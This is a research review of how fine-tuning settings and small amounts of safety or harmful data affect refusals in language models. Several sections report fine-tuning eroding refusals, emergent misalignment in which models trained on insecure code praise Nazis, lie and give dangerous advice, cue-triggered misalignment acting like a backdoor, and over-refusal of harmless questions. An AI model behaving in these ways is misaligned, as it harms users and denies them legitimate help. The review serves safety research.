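Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses with the worst rating. It was 0.3% before fine-tuning and rose to the following levels after one pass over the data:

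| Batch size | Steps (approximate) | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,110 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the harmfulness rate by about a quarter to a third. Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold had a larger effect, roughly doubling harmfulness at every batch size. The small differences, such as the single response separating batches of 64 and 128 at the lower learning rate, mean little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

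### Better settings on Dolly

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of this loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 harmless instructions with answers, and varied the batch size, learning rate, gradient accumulation and number of epochs. Their main test used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. A response counted as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This is a crude measure, because a model can call something illegal and then explain how to do it.

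With the usual settings, the attack success rate of the larger model was 15.96%, or 83 of the 520 requests. With the best settings, it was 4.62%, or 24 requests. Usefulness, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 on a set of ordinary tasks, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the best settings cut the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08% but slightly lowered usefulness. After training on Dolly, the best settings also lowered the model's score on complex but harmless requests from 80.5% to 74.8%, a drop not reflected in the main usefulness score.

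The drop from 15.96% to 4.62% came from changing several settings together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Kim and colleagues also tested batch size separately, with 16, 64 and 256 examples for the larger model and 16 and 32 for the smaller one. They plot these results without printing the values, and conclude that small batches and high learning rates put refusals at risk. More gradient accumulation, which also enlarges the batch, lowered the attack success rate too.

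Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs, up to ten, when a setting made the model learn more slowly. This can't have equalized the number of steps, because one epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 56 with a batch size of 256. Even ten epochs at the largest batch size involve fewer steps than one epoch at the smallest.

The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on samples from Orca, another public instruction set, the attack success rate was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. The problem also occurs in models other than Llama-2. Under the usual settings, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rate to 63% in a Qwen2.5 model and 49% in a Phi-3 model, and better settings lowered these to 13% and 18%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a rise from 7% to 41% after standard fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

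### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no safety data. During training, the software keeps a running average of the weights and updates it after each step:

new average = w × previous average + (1 − w) × current weights

The developer uses this average, which starts from the original model, in place of the last weights. On Dolly, the attack success rate was 10.19% with w at 0.01, fell to 2.70% at 0.25 and reached zero at 0.4. Usefulness was 4.33 with w at 0.25, close to the 4.46 of ordinary fine-tuning, but dropped to 3.29 at 0.4.

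This formula does not seem able to produce that result. With w at 0.25, the original model's share of the average falls to about one in a million after ten steps, so the average should be almost identical to the latest weights. The result would make more sense if every step pulled the weights back towards the original model, as some of the paper's wording suggests. The paper also gives two values for w, 0.1 where it describes the experiments and 0.25 where it compares settings.

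A simpler experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret because it left the training unchanged. After fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues mixed the new weights with the original ones. With equal shares of each, the attack success rate was apparently below 3%, while usefulness remained fairly steady. This mix halves the fine-tuned model's distance from the original, so that distance clearly matters.

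### Safety training followed by other tasks

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, studied the same problem by training a model on two tasks in succession. They used Llama-2 7B before any chat training, because refusals would have interfered with their measurements. The safety task was labelling statements as toxic or not (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), or responding well to criticism of an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The other task tested science knowledge (ARC) or common sense (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0). Each dataset except SaFeRDialogues had roughly 2,240 training examples. Each stage took 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16.

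The first number in each cell is how many percentage points of accuracy the safety task lost when it came first. The second is how many the other task lost when the order was reversed. Each is an average of three runs.

| Safety task | ARC | CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.87 / 0.1 | 3.98 / −0.05 | 38.05 / 9.29 |
| BBQ | 43.45 / 1.02 | 46.85 / 16.87 | 13.52 / 7.37 |
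| SaFeRDialogues | 3.21 / 0.38 | 0.84 / −0.03 | 4.36 / −1.00 |

The safety task lost more accuracy in all nine pairs, an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. The losses varied greatly with the second task, which suggests that much depends on how the two tasks conflict. Retraining on 5% of the safety data restored most of the lost accuracy, so the model had evidently retained some of what it had learned.

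Ung and colleagues list batch size among the factors they study but report no comparison of batch sizes. They did vary the learning rate, and found that a higher rate in the second stage led to more forgetting. A higher rate in the first stage led to less forgetting for two of the safety tasks and more for the third.

They explain the pattern with an approximation. If the first stage ends near a minimum of its loss, later training raises that loss by at most about

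½ × ρ × (distance moved)²

where ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction. BBQ and ToxiGen ended in much sharper minima than the other tasks, and across the six tasks curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six points are few, but the formula makes a clear prediction. Halving the distance that later training moves the weights should cut the damage to about a quarter.

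### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues base their explanation of their results on a similar picture from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four open chat models by increasing amounts in random directions. Refusals held up to a certain distance and then disappeared almost at once, while scores on ordinary knowledge questions declined gradually from the start. They call the region where refusals hold the "safety basin". When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the weights moved further from their starting point with each epoch until they left the basin.

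On this account, a small batch gives noisy gradients, a high learning rate turns them into large steps, and together they move the weights out of the region where the model still refuses. Peng and colleagues did not vary the batch size. Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights and found that refusals had vanished once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while usefulness declined only slowly.

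A rough calculation suggests that random movement alone can't explain the loss. As long as gradient noise dominates, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. For 900 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, that is 0.0006, or about a seventh of the level at which random noise removed the refusals. Random movement would take about 40,000 steps to reach that level. Fine-tuning must therefore move the weights in directions that damage refusals more than random ones do.

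Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found that such directions exist. In Qwen2.5-7B, the basin was narrower along the direction in which fine-tuning on Alpaca moves the weights than along random directions. In the worst direction they could find, the model lost all its abilities almost immediately. They also prove that if a developer adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, fine-tuning can change a benchmark score between 0 and 1 by at most

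distance moved / (√(2π) × σ)

For the paper's σ of 0.003, this guarantee covers only weight changes with a total length of up to 0.0075. The harmless random noise, spread over 7 billion weights, has a total length of about 250. The safe distance in a random direction is thus more than 30,000 times the distance the theorem can guarantee for every direction.

Models also differ in whether refusals are especially fragile. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, refusals survived about as much random change as basic language ability, while in a Mistral model they failed after much less. A later version of the paper, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reports that larger models withstand more random change.

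### Less noise or less movement?

Large batches may help simply because they involve fewer steps at the same learning rate, which leaves the weights closer to where they started. The lower noise in each gradient may have nothing to do with it.

Assuming the runs used AdamW, the Alpaca results provide a partial test of whether less noise itself protects refusals. If it does, a larger batch should still help when the learning rate is raised enough to make up for the missing steps. Under the square-root rule, going from a batch of 16 to 128 requires multiplying the learning rate by 2.8. In the nearest pair of runs in the table, the learning rate was 2.5 times higher with the large batch, and the harmfulness rate was 34.2%, compared with 23.6% with the small batch. By this estimate, the weights drifted about equally far in both runs, and the larger batch gave no protection.

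In another comparison, however, lower noise may have helped the larger batch. Using the lower learning rate for both runs, Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 13.0% after five epochs with a batch of 128 (about 1,950 steps) and 20.6% after one epoch with a batch of 32 (1,560 steps). The larger-batch run took more steps, so distance should not explain its lower rate. But that run also repeated its data five times, and Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting makes a model worse at answering harmful requests, as it does with other requests. If so, the lower rate reflects less competent answers and not more refusals.

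Overfitting might also explain an odd result in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025). After training on 100 harmless Dolly examples chosen because they damage refusals, models were most harmful at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Smaller batches should have done more damage, whether the cause is the number of steps or the noise in each one, because they increase both.

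Other work suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters too, as well as noise and how far they move. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights during fine-tuning on harmless data and finds a steady drift towards directions associated with harmful answers. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), every run took 250 steps from the same checkpoint. Training on ordinary Alpaca examples left safety almost unchanged, but keeping the answers and rewriting the questions so that the original model tended to refuse them damaged it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), avoiding examples whose gradients conflict strongly with refusal lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 54.2% in one setting. This is still a severe loss of safety, and the paper concludes that general drift is enough to break refusals.

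Kim and colleagues found that attack success rises with the distance between the fine-tuned and the original weights, but they did not compare batch sizes at equal distance. Their mixing method would allow that comparison with little extra compute. An experimenter could train at several batch sizes, using the best learning rate for each, and then shrink every run's total weight change to the same length before testing the models. If the large-batch models still refused more often at equal usefulness, distance could not be the reason. A second set of runs could keep the learning rate and number of steps the same and add artificial noise to large-batch gradients until they were as noisy as small-batch ones. If refusals then fell to the small-batch level, noise would be the cause. Both tests would need several random seeds.

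### Keeping a refusal is different from learning one

All the chat models in these experiments could already refuse before fine-tuning, so the results measure only forgetting. A setting that barely changes the model will always do well on that measure. For a developer who wants to teach a new refusal through rare examples, such a small change is a drawback, as it was for the invented facts in OLMo. Raising the learning rate would offset this, but in the Alpaca runs a higher learning rate increased the loss of refusals by more than the larger batch had reduced it.

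The batches are also tiny by pretraining standards. A single Kimi K2 batch has more sequences than the whole Dolly dataset has examples, and at that batch size one pass through Alpaca would take about three steps. A fine-tuning run that short would end before the weights had moved far, so the trend from 16 to 256 examples can't simply be extended to pretraining batches.

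## How little refusal, honesty or harmful data changes a fine-tuned model

A developer can counter the loss of refusals during fine-tuning by adding a little safety data to the training set. Several studies have measured how much a given number of these examples improves safety, but none seems to have varied both the number of examples and the batch size. The expected number of safety examples per batch is the batch size times their share of the data.

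### A hundred refusals among 20,000 ordinary examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They trained for three epochs with a batch size of 128. The safety examples came from a public set of 2,483. Other researchers had made that set by turning red-team prompts into plain instructions and having a language model write safe responses.

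A scoring model then rated the answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Pham and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on a second benchmark. The table compares randomly chosen safety examples with a selection of only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm.

| Safety examples | Share of the data | Expected per batch | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, varied refusals | Attack success rate, random choice |
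|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 0.3 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 39% |
| 150 | 0.74% | 1.0 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 0.05% more data cut harmfulness by up to 41%. The 0.05% looks like a misprint for 0.5%, because the 41% matches a drop from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples added to 20,000. 0.05% would be only 10 examples, and the study never added fewer than 50. The 41% drop was also lucky, because the same selection method did slightly worse with 150 examples, scoring 1.44. The selection method in the table, which Pham and colleagues repeated with different samples, cut the score by 33% with 100 examples.

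With 100 safety examples, only about 47% of the training steps include one, so a model evidently doesn't need a refusal in every batch. The harm score falls about as fast below one example per batch as just above it. Clarke and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, first appeared near one poisoned example per batch. But at a fixed batch size, the total number of examples and the number per batch rise together, so the table can't show which matters. With a batch size of 1,024, the same 100 examples would still give 300 exposures, but they would average five per batch, and the run would take 59 steps instead of 471.

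The kind of example mattered most when few were added. In a preliminary test by Pham and colleagues, adding 50 refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than adding 50 safe but compliant answers to such requests. With 150 examples, choosing at random gave a score of 1.48, an even spread over types of harm gave 1.32, and an even spread of refusals gave only 1.19. With 500 examples, these differences nearly vanished.

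### What the model already knows

Pham and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 and on its instruction-tuned version, which Meta had already trained for safety. Going from 50 to 100 randomly chosen safety examples lowered the harm score by 14% in Llama 3, from 2.09 to 1.80, and by 35% in the instruction-tuned version, from 1.28 to 0.83. The larger drop in the instruction-tuned version is what one would expect if the examples mostly restore refusals the model has already learned. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covers only two amounts of safety data and has no baseline without any.

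An earlier experiment shows where such reactivated refusals fail. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six epochs on GSM8K, about 7,500 school maths problems, and mixed in one pass over all 2,483 examples from the same publicly available safety dataset. The safety examples made up about 5% of training exposures, so a batch of 32 would contain one or two of them.

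Lyu and colleagues used a plain chat format to test the models on 400 direct harmful requests. The attack success rate was 2.75% before fine-tuning, 11% after training on maths alone and 0.25% when the safety data was added. They also tested 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour. On these, the rate rose from 4% to 22% after maths training, and adding the safety data only reduced it to 14%. The safety examples were short, direct requests, and they protected much less well against requests that resembled the maths data.

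*STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), is a set of 1,000 safety examples. A set this small would often count as a low dose, but safety examples weren't a small share of the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on this set alone for five epochs, with a default batch size of 128. Every batch therefore contained only safety data, and the whole run took about 40 steps.

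The models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On four safety benchmarks, the average share of safe responses rose by 40 percentage points. The smallest model's share rose from 35.8% to 90.3% and the largest's from 68.4% to 96.1%. Scores on maths, coding and science tests fell by 1.1 points on average.

After training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 70.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% after training on STAR-1's thousand. Training on a random thousand examples from SafeChain gave 67.1%, so the other 39,000 added only 3.5 points. To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 41,000 harmful requests, each with the relevant safety policy, and had it reason about them. They kept only responses that GPT-4o gave full marks on three criteria, then cut these to a balanced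 set of a thousand. When the model was trained on a thousand responses with lower marks instead, it responded safely 83.9% of the time.

The format of the safety examples also had to suit the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the safety rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model dropped from 90.3% to 54.1%. Ordinary chat models of similar sizes did slightly better without the reasoning. The effect of a given number of safety examples therefore depends heavily on what they contain and which model trains on them.

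### Over-refusal

More safety data also makes models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Researchers often measure this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose noticeably with the number of safety examples, while the gains in safety shrank. In their table, going from 500 to 1,000 random examples improved the harm score by only 0.07, which probably doesn't justify the added over-refusal.

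In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, so refusals made up 4.8% of the data. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The two refusal rates rose together during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% for a time.

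Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how one training step on a prompt x with response y changes the model's output on another prompt x′:

change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores for x, so it is large when the model is far from giving the response y. K measures how similar the gradients for the two prompts are, and A turns changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula is applied to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. K was high throughout training between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, so each refusal example pushed the model towards refusing both.

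In this approximation, changing the learning rate or batch size scales wanted and unwanted refusals by the same factor. A larger batch might weaken or strengthen both, but teaching the model to tell them apart requires different data or a different loss.

Wang and colleagues wrote harmless variants of the STAR-1 requests and added up to 915 of them, with helpful answers, to the training data. In two models, the share of XSTest questions answered without a refusal rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The added examples only partly corrected the excessive refusals, and they reversed some of the safety gained from training on refusals.

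Lu and colleagues changed the loss instead. Before the usual safety training, they trained the model to represent 500 harmful and 250 harmless prompts differently in its middle layers. They report that this reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, which was also one of the five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence.

This method's loss compares pairs of prompts within a batch, so the model can't learn the difference between the two kinds from a batch that lacks one of them. Lu and colleagues therefore balanced the two kinds when sampling. If such prompts were instead rare and scattered through ordinary data, a small batch would seldom contain a useful pair, but a very large one nearly always would.

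### Harmful data and emergent misalignment

Small amounts of harmful data can change much more than the behaviour they demonstrate. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it more strictly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning that appears on prompts outside the training domain, has content from outside that domain, and isn't just a loss of ability.

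Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch, which took 43 steps at a batch size of 128. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, even though every training example was harmful.

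The misbehaviour also appeared later than the skill. At step 8, after about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code but showed no significant misalignment elsewhere. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't access GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual value instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

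A larger batch at an unchanged learning rate might reduce emergent misalignment simply because the weights move less. Smaller weight changes may also explain the refusal results in the Alpaca runs.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for this reading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it from a high value, and others cycled it up and down. The researchers also varied the warm-up, during which the rate rises to its peak, from 5 to 80 of about 300 steps.

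They then searched for a schedule that taught the model the financial advice at least as well as another but left it better aligned elsewhere. Among all pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score, the largest gap in score was about 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest gap was only 1.5 points, so the 16-point gap was mostly sampling noise. Models with lower training loss tended to behave worse on those 320 questions, and the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84.

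This fits the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein saw. Once a model can do the narrow task, its loss can keep falling as it grows more confident. In most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, misalignment rose with the logarithm of that fall.

Batch size isn't among the changes that Zhang and colleagues list. If their result extends to it, runs at two batch sizes that reach the same loss on the harmful data should damage the model about equally. It may not extend, because every schedule they tried used the same number of examples per gradient. In the memorization experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, runs with different learning rates memorized different amounts at equal training loss. A direct test would take little compute. It would repeat the financial-advice run at batch sizes of, say, 16, 128 and 1,024, retune the learning rate each time, and compare alignment at matched loss.

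### Diluting harmful examples with ordinary chat

In a real training set, harmful examples would be mixed with harmless ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch, with a batch size of 4. Dilution seemed to prevent nearly all misaligned answers to the usual questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most about 2.1%.

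They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure code:

| Share of insecure code | Expected per batch of 4 | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment with this cue was still present when only 5% of the examples were harmful, or one in every five batches on average. Increasing the harmful share from 20% to 90% raised misalignment by less than three percentage points in GPT-4o. So ordinary chat did little to erase the behaviour and mostly taught the model to confine it to certain prompts. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then declined.

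In another test, the harmful and harmless data were both recipes. Fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. The fish theme works much like a backdoor trigger, though nobody chose it as one. The safe recipes probably help the model learn the distinction, as the clean number lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

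*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern without dilution. It measured how far each test prompt lay from the average of the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may narrow a model's misalignment without removing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned their models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, but prompts that resembled code still produced misaligned answers. Tests of whether a large batch weakens the effect of harmful examples should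 therefore include prompts similar to those examples. Without them, misalignment that appears on fewer kinds of prompts could be mistaken for misalignment that is weaker overall.

The same caution may apply to refusals, because the model Lyu and colleagues trained also seems to have linked a behaviour to how the prompts looked.

### From refusals to honesty

The doses above are for refusals, and there is reason to doubt that they apply to honesty. A refusal is short, fairly standard and already familiar to most chat models, so the new data mainly has to teach them when to refuse. Admitting uncertainty or reporting one's own mistakes takes a different form in a medical answer, a coding task and a summary. A model that has never learned to do these things would probably need more examples, and certainly more varied ones.

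Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this contrast in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They wrote good and bad responses to prompts from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They then fine-tuned models on the bad responses from one combination of topic and task and measured how far the misbehaviour spread. It spread fairly evenly to other topics but was usually strongest on the task used in training.

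Realigning the models was easier than misaligning them. When Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models on good responses from a single combination, almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. Their alignment score covers truthfulness as well as safety, so narrow data can apparently restore general honesty. But each combination had 4,100 training prompts, which is not a small amount, and cues like those Dubiński and colleagues used might still bring out the misaligned behaviour.

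In a companion experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, which let them control how well it performed each task. New behaviour spread more widely when they trained it on a task the model already performed well. By analogy, a new honesty norm might spread more widely if developers demonstrate it on tasks the model already performs well, though nothing in the artificial language corresponds to honesty.

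Dilution can weaken learning of wholly new content even when the number of examples stays the same. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. The extra text made Llama 3.2 1B noticeably less likely to adopt the false facts, but had a much smaller effect on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. The success of the simple backdoors, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the number of examples. Learning an honesty norm may be more like learning the false facts than learning a backdoor.

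None of these experiments trains the same model on equal numbers of refusal and honesty examples, so the size of the difference is still a guess. An informative experiment would take one model with safety training and one without, fine-tune both on the same ordinary data plus 50 to 1,000 examples of each kind, and test them in unfamiliar contexts. Repeating it at two or three batch sizes would also show whether averaging over the batch weakens the effect of honesty examples more than that of refusals.

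These amounts of data come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer writes the response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the training software rewards the better ones. Common methods sample several answers to a prompt and train the model on the differences in their rewards. If a model refuses a red-team prompt in three of eight attempts, the rewards differ and provide a clear signal. If it never admits a mistake, all eight attempts get the same low reward and the model learns nothing from the example, however often it appears. Creating a new behaviour could therefore require even more data, relative to reviving an old one, than it does in supervised training. A larger batch would help only if it included enough attempts to produce a rare success.

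## Placing rare safety data in very large batches

A developer who mixes safety data into a pretraining run has to choose what share of the training data it makes up, how evenly to spread it, whether to repeat examples or give them extra weight, and when in the run to use them. Batch size matters for all of these choices, but no published study seems to have tested any of them on pretraining safety data at more than one batch size.

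### Random sampling and quotas

If the software draws every sequence at random and a batch contains m safety examples on average, the share of batches with none is very close to e^(−m). That share is about 5% when the average is three and about 61% when it is 0.5.

A quota fixes the number instead. The software puts exactly three safety examples in every batch, or one in every second batch if the average is 0.5. The total number of exposures stays the same, but more steps include at least one:

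| Average per batch | Batches with none, random | Steps with an example, random | Steps with an example, quota | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | almost 100% | 100% | almost none |

The quota matters most at around one example per batch, but even then it helps only if the model learns more from exposures in separate steps than from exposures in the same step. With plain gradient descent, it hardly learns more from separate steps. It should with Adam, at least in the weights that only rare data move, and the backdoor results of Souly and colleagues also suggest this.

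A quota also prevents the long gaps between safety examples that occur by chance. Over 16,384 random batches, the longest gap would be about 18 batches if each contained an average of 0.5 safety examples, and about 3 if the average were three. But gaps of that length made almost no difference to the rare task that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo's data, so this is a weak reason to use a quota.

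A better reason for quotas is that they reduce gradient noise. In the earlier illustration of a direction that only rare examples affect, all the noise came from the varying number of rare examples in a batch. A quota in every batch removes that source and leaves only the differences among the rare examples. The case for quotas is inferred from this kind of arithmetic, but they add almost no overhead. The quota has to apply to the whole batch rather than to each chip's share, because most chips will have no safety examples.

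### Repeating, weighting and writing new examples

A developer who wants safety data to have six times as much influence could show the model each safety example six times as often, multiply each example's loss by six, or write five new examples for each existing one.

If batches contain an average of 0.5 safety examples, showing each example six times as often raises the average to three and cuts the share of batches without one from 61% to 5%. Weighting each example six times as heavily still leaves 61% of batches without one, but makes the safety examples' contribution to the gradient six times as large in the rest. If p is the share of training examples that are safety examples, the noise scale in the direction that only they affect is (1 − p)/p. Weighting doesn't change this, because the size of the gradient cancels out. Showing each example w times as often divides the noise scale by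 about w, to (1 − wp)/(wp).

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that oversampling rare data and giving it more weight produce the same gradient when each step uses the whole dataset, but that weighting is at least as noisy when steps use random batches. They tested this on translation from English, with 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The variance of the gradient lengths was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling. The model learned Romanian faster with oversampling, but it overfitted when the researchers oversampled too heavily. With enough training, the two methods reached the same loss. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) makes a similar argument about variance for classifiers.

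The difference between the methods should shrink in very large batches. If every batch already contains fifty safety examples, its gradient is close to the full-dataset gradient, and the methods are equivalent when training on that gradient.

The effect of weighting also depends on the optimizer. Kunstner and colleagues found that weighting helped plain gradient descent learn rare classes but brought no improvement when added to Adam. Adam cancels out gradient size on any parameter that only rare data move, so multiplying their loss by six has little effect there. On parameters shared with common text, the rare data's contribution to the update would still grow almost sixfold. Because weighting under Adam affects parameters unevenly, repetition seems the safer default, although this is again an inference for refusals.

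Putting two copies of an example in the same batch has the same effect as doubling its loss weight, so repetition differs from weighting only when the copies are used in separate training steps.

Unlike either method, adding new examples of the same kind partly averages out the quirks of each example's wording and leaves what the examples have in common. Six copies of one refusal would all share the same quirks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on search queries and found that varied samples led to much better results on new queries than repeated ones did. It is fairly safe to infer that the same holds for refusals.

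### Share thresholds

Gu and colleagues got their models to learn more facts by dropping some of the biographies and repeating the rest. This seems to contradict the advice above, but biographies are independent of each other, so each additional person is something new to learn and leaves fewer exposures for everyone else. By contrast, another refusal of the same kind is one more exposure to the same rule. When safety data is a tiny share of the total, it may therefore be better to limit the number of separate norms than the number of examples of each.

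Recall rises steeply above the reported threshold. The 70-million-parameter model recalled 7.3% of the facts at a share of 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 40.4% at 40%, averaged over three runs. As the share fell, the number of steps needed to reach 40% recall grew faster than exponentially.

Larger models have lower thresholds. In the paper's theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

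1 / M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. A pilot run on a small model may therefore suggest that a small share of safety data is useless when it would be enough for the full-size model.

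Adding shorter text also helped. Gu and colleagues added compressed versions of real Wikipedia biographies, with only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the overall share of biographies at 10%. When the compressed text amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, the model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about twenty times as many. By analogy, brief refusals could accompany long red-team transcripts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

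Thresholds also appeared in a task that required learning a general rule rather than isolated facts. The models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points, and most test problems were new to them. As with the biographies, they learned almost nothing until the share of slope examples passed a certain level. A refusal rule that a model hasn't yet learned may have such a threshold too.

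### Repeated data favours smaller batches

Safety data is scarce, so developers will often have to repeat it. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models many times over on the same billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and the number of passes. The table gives the lowest held-out loss for two of the batch sizes:

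| Model size | Batch of 512 sequences | Batch of 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million parameters | 3.416 | 3.332 |
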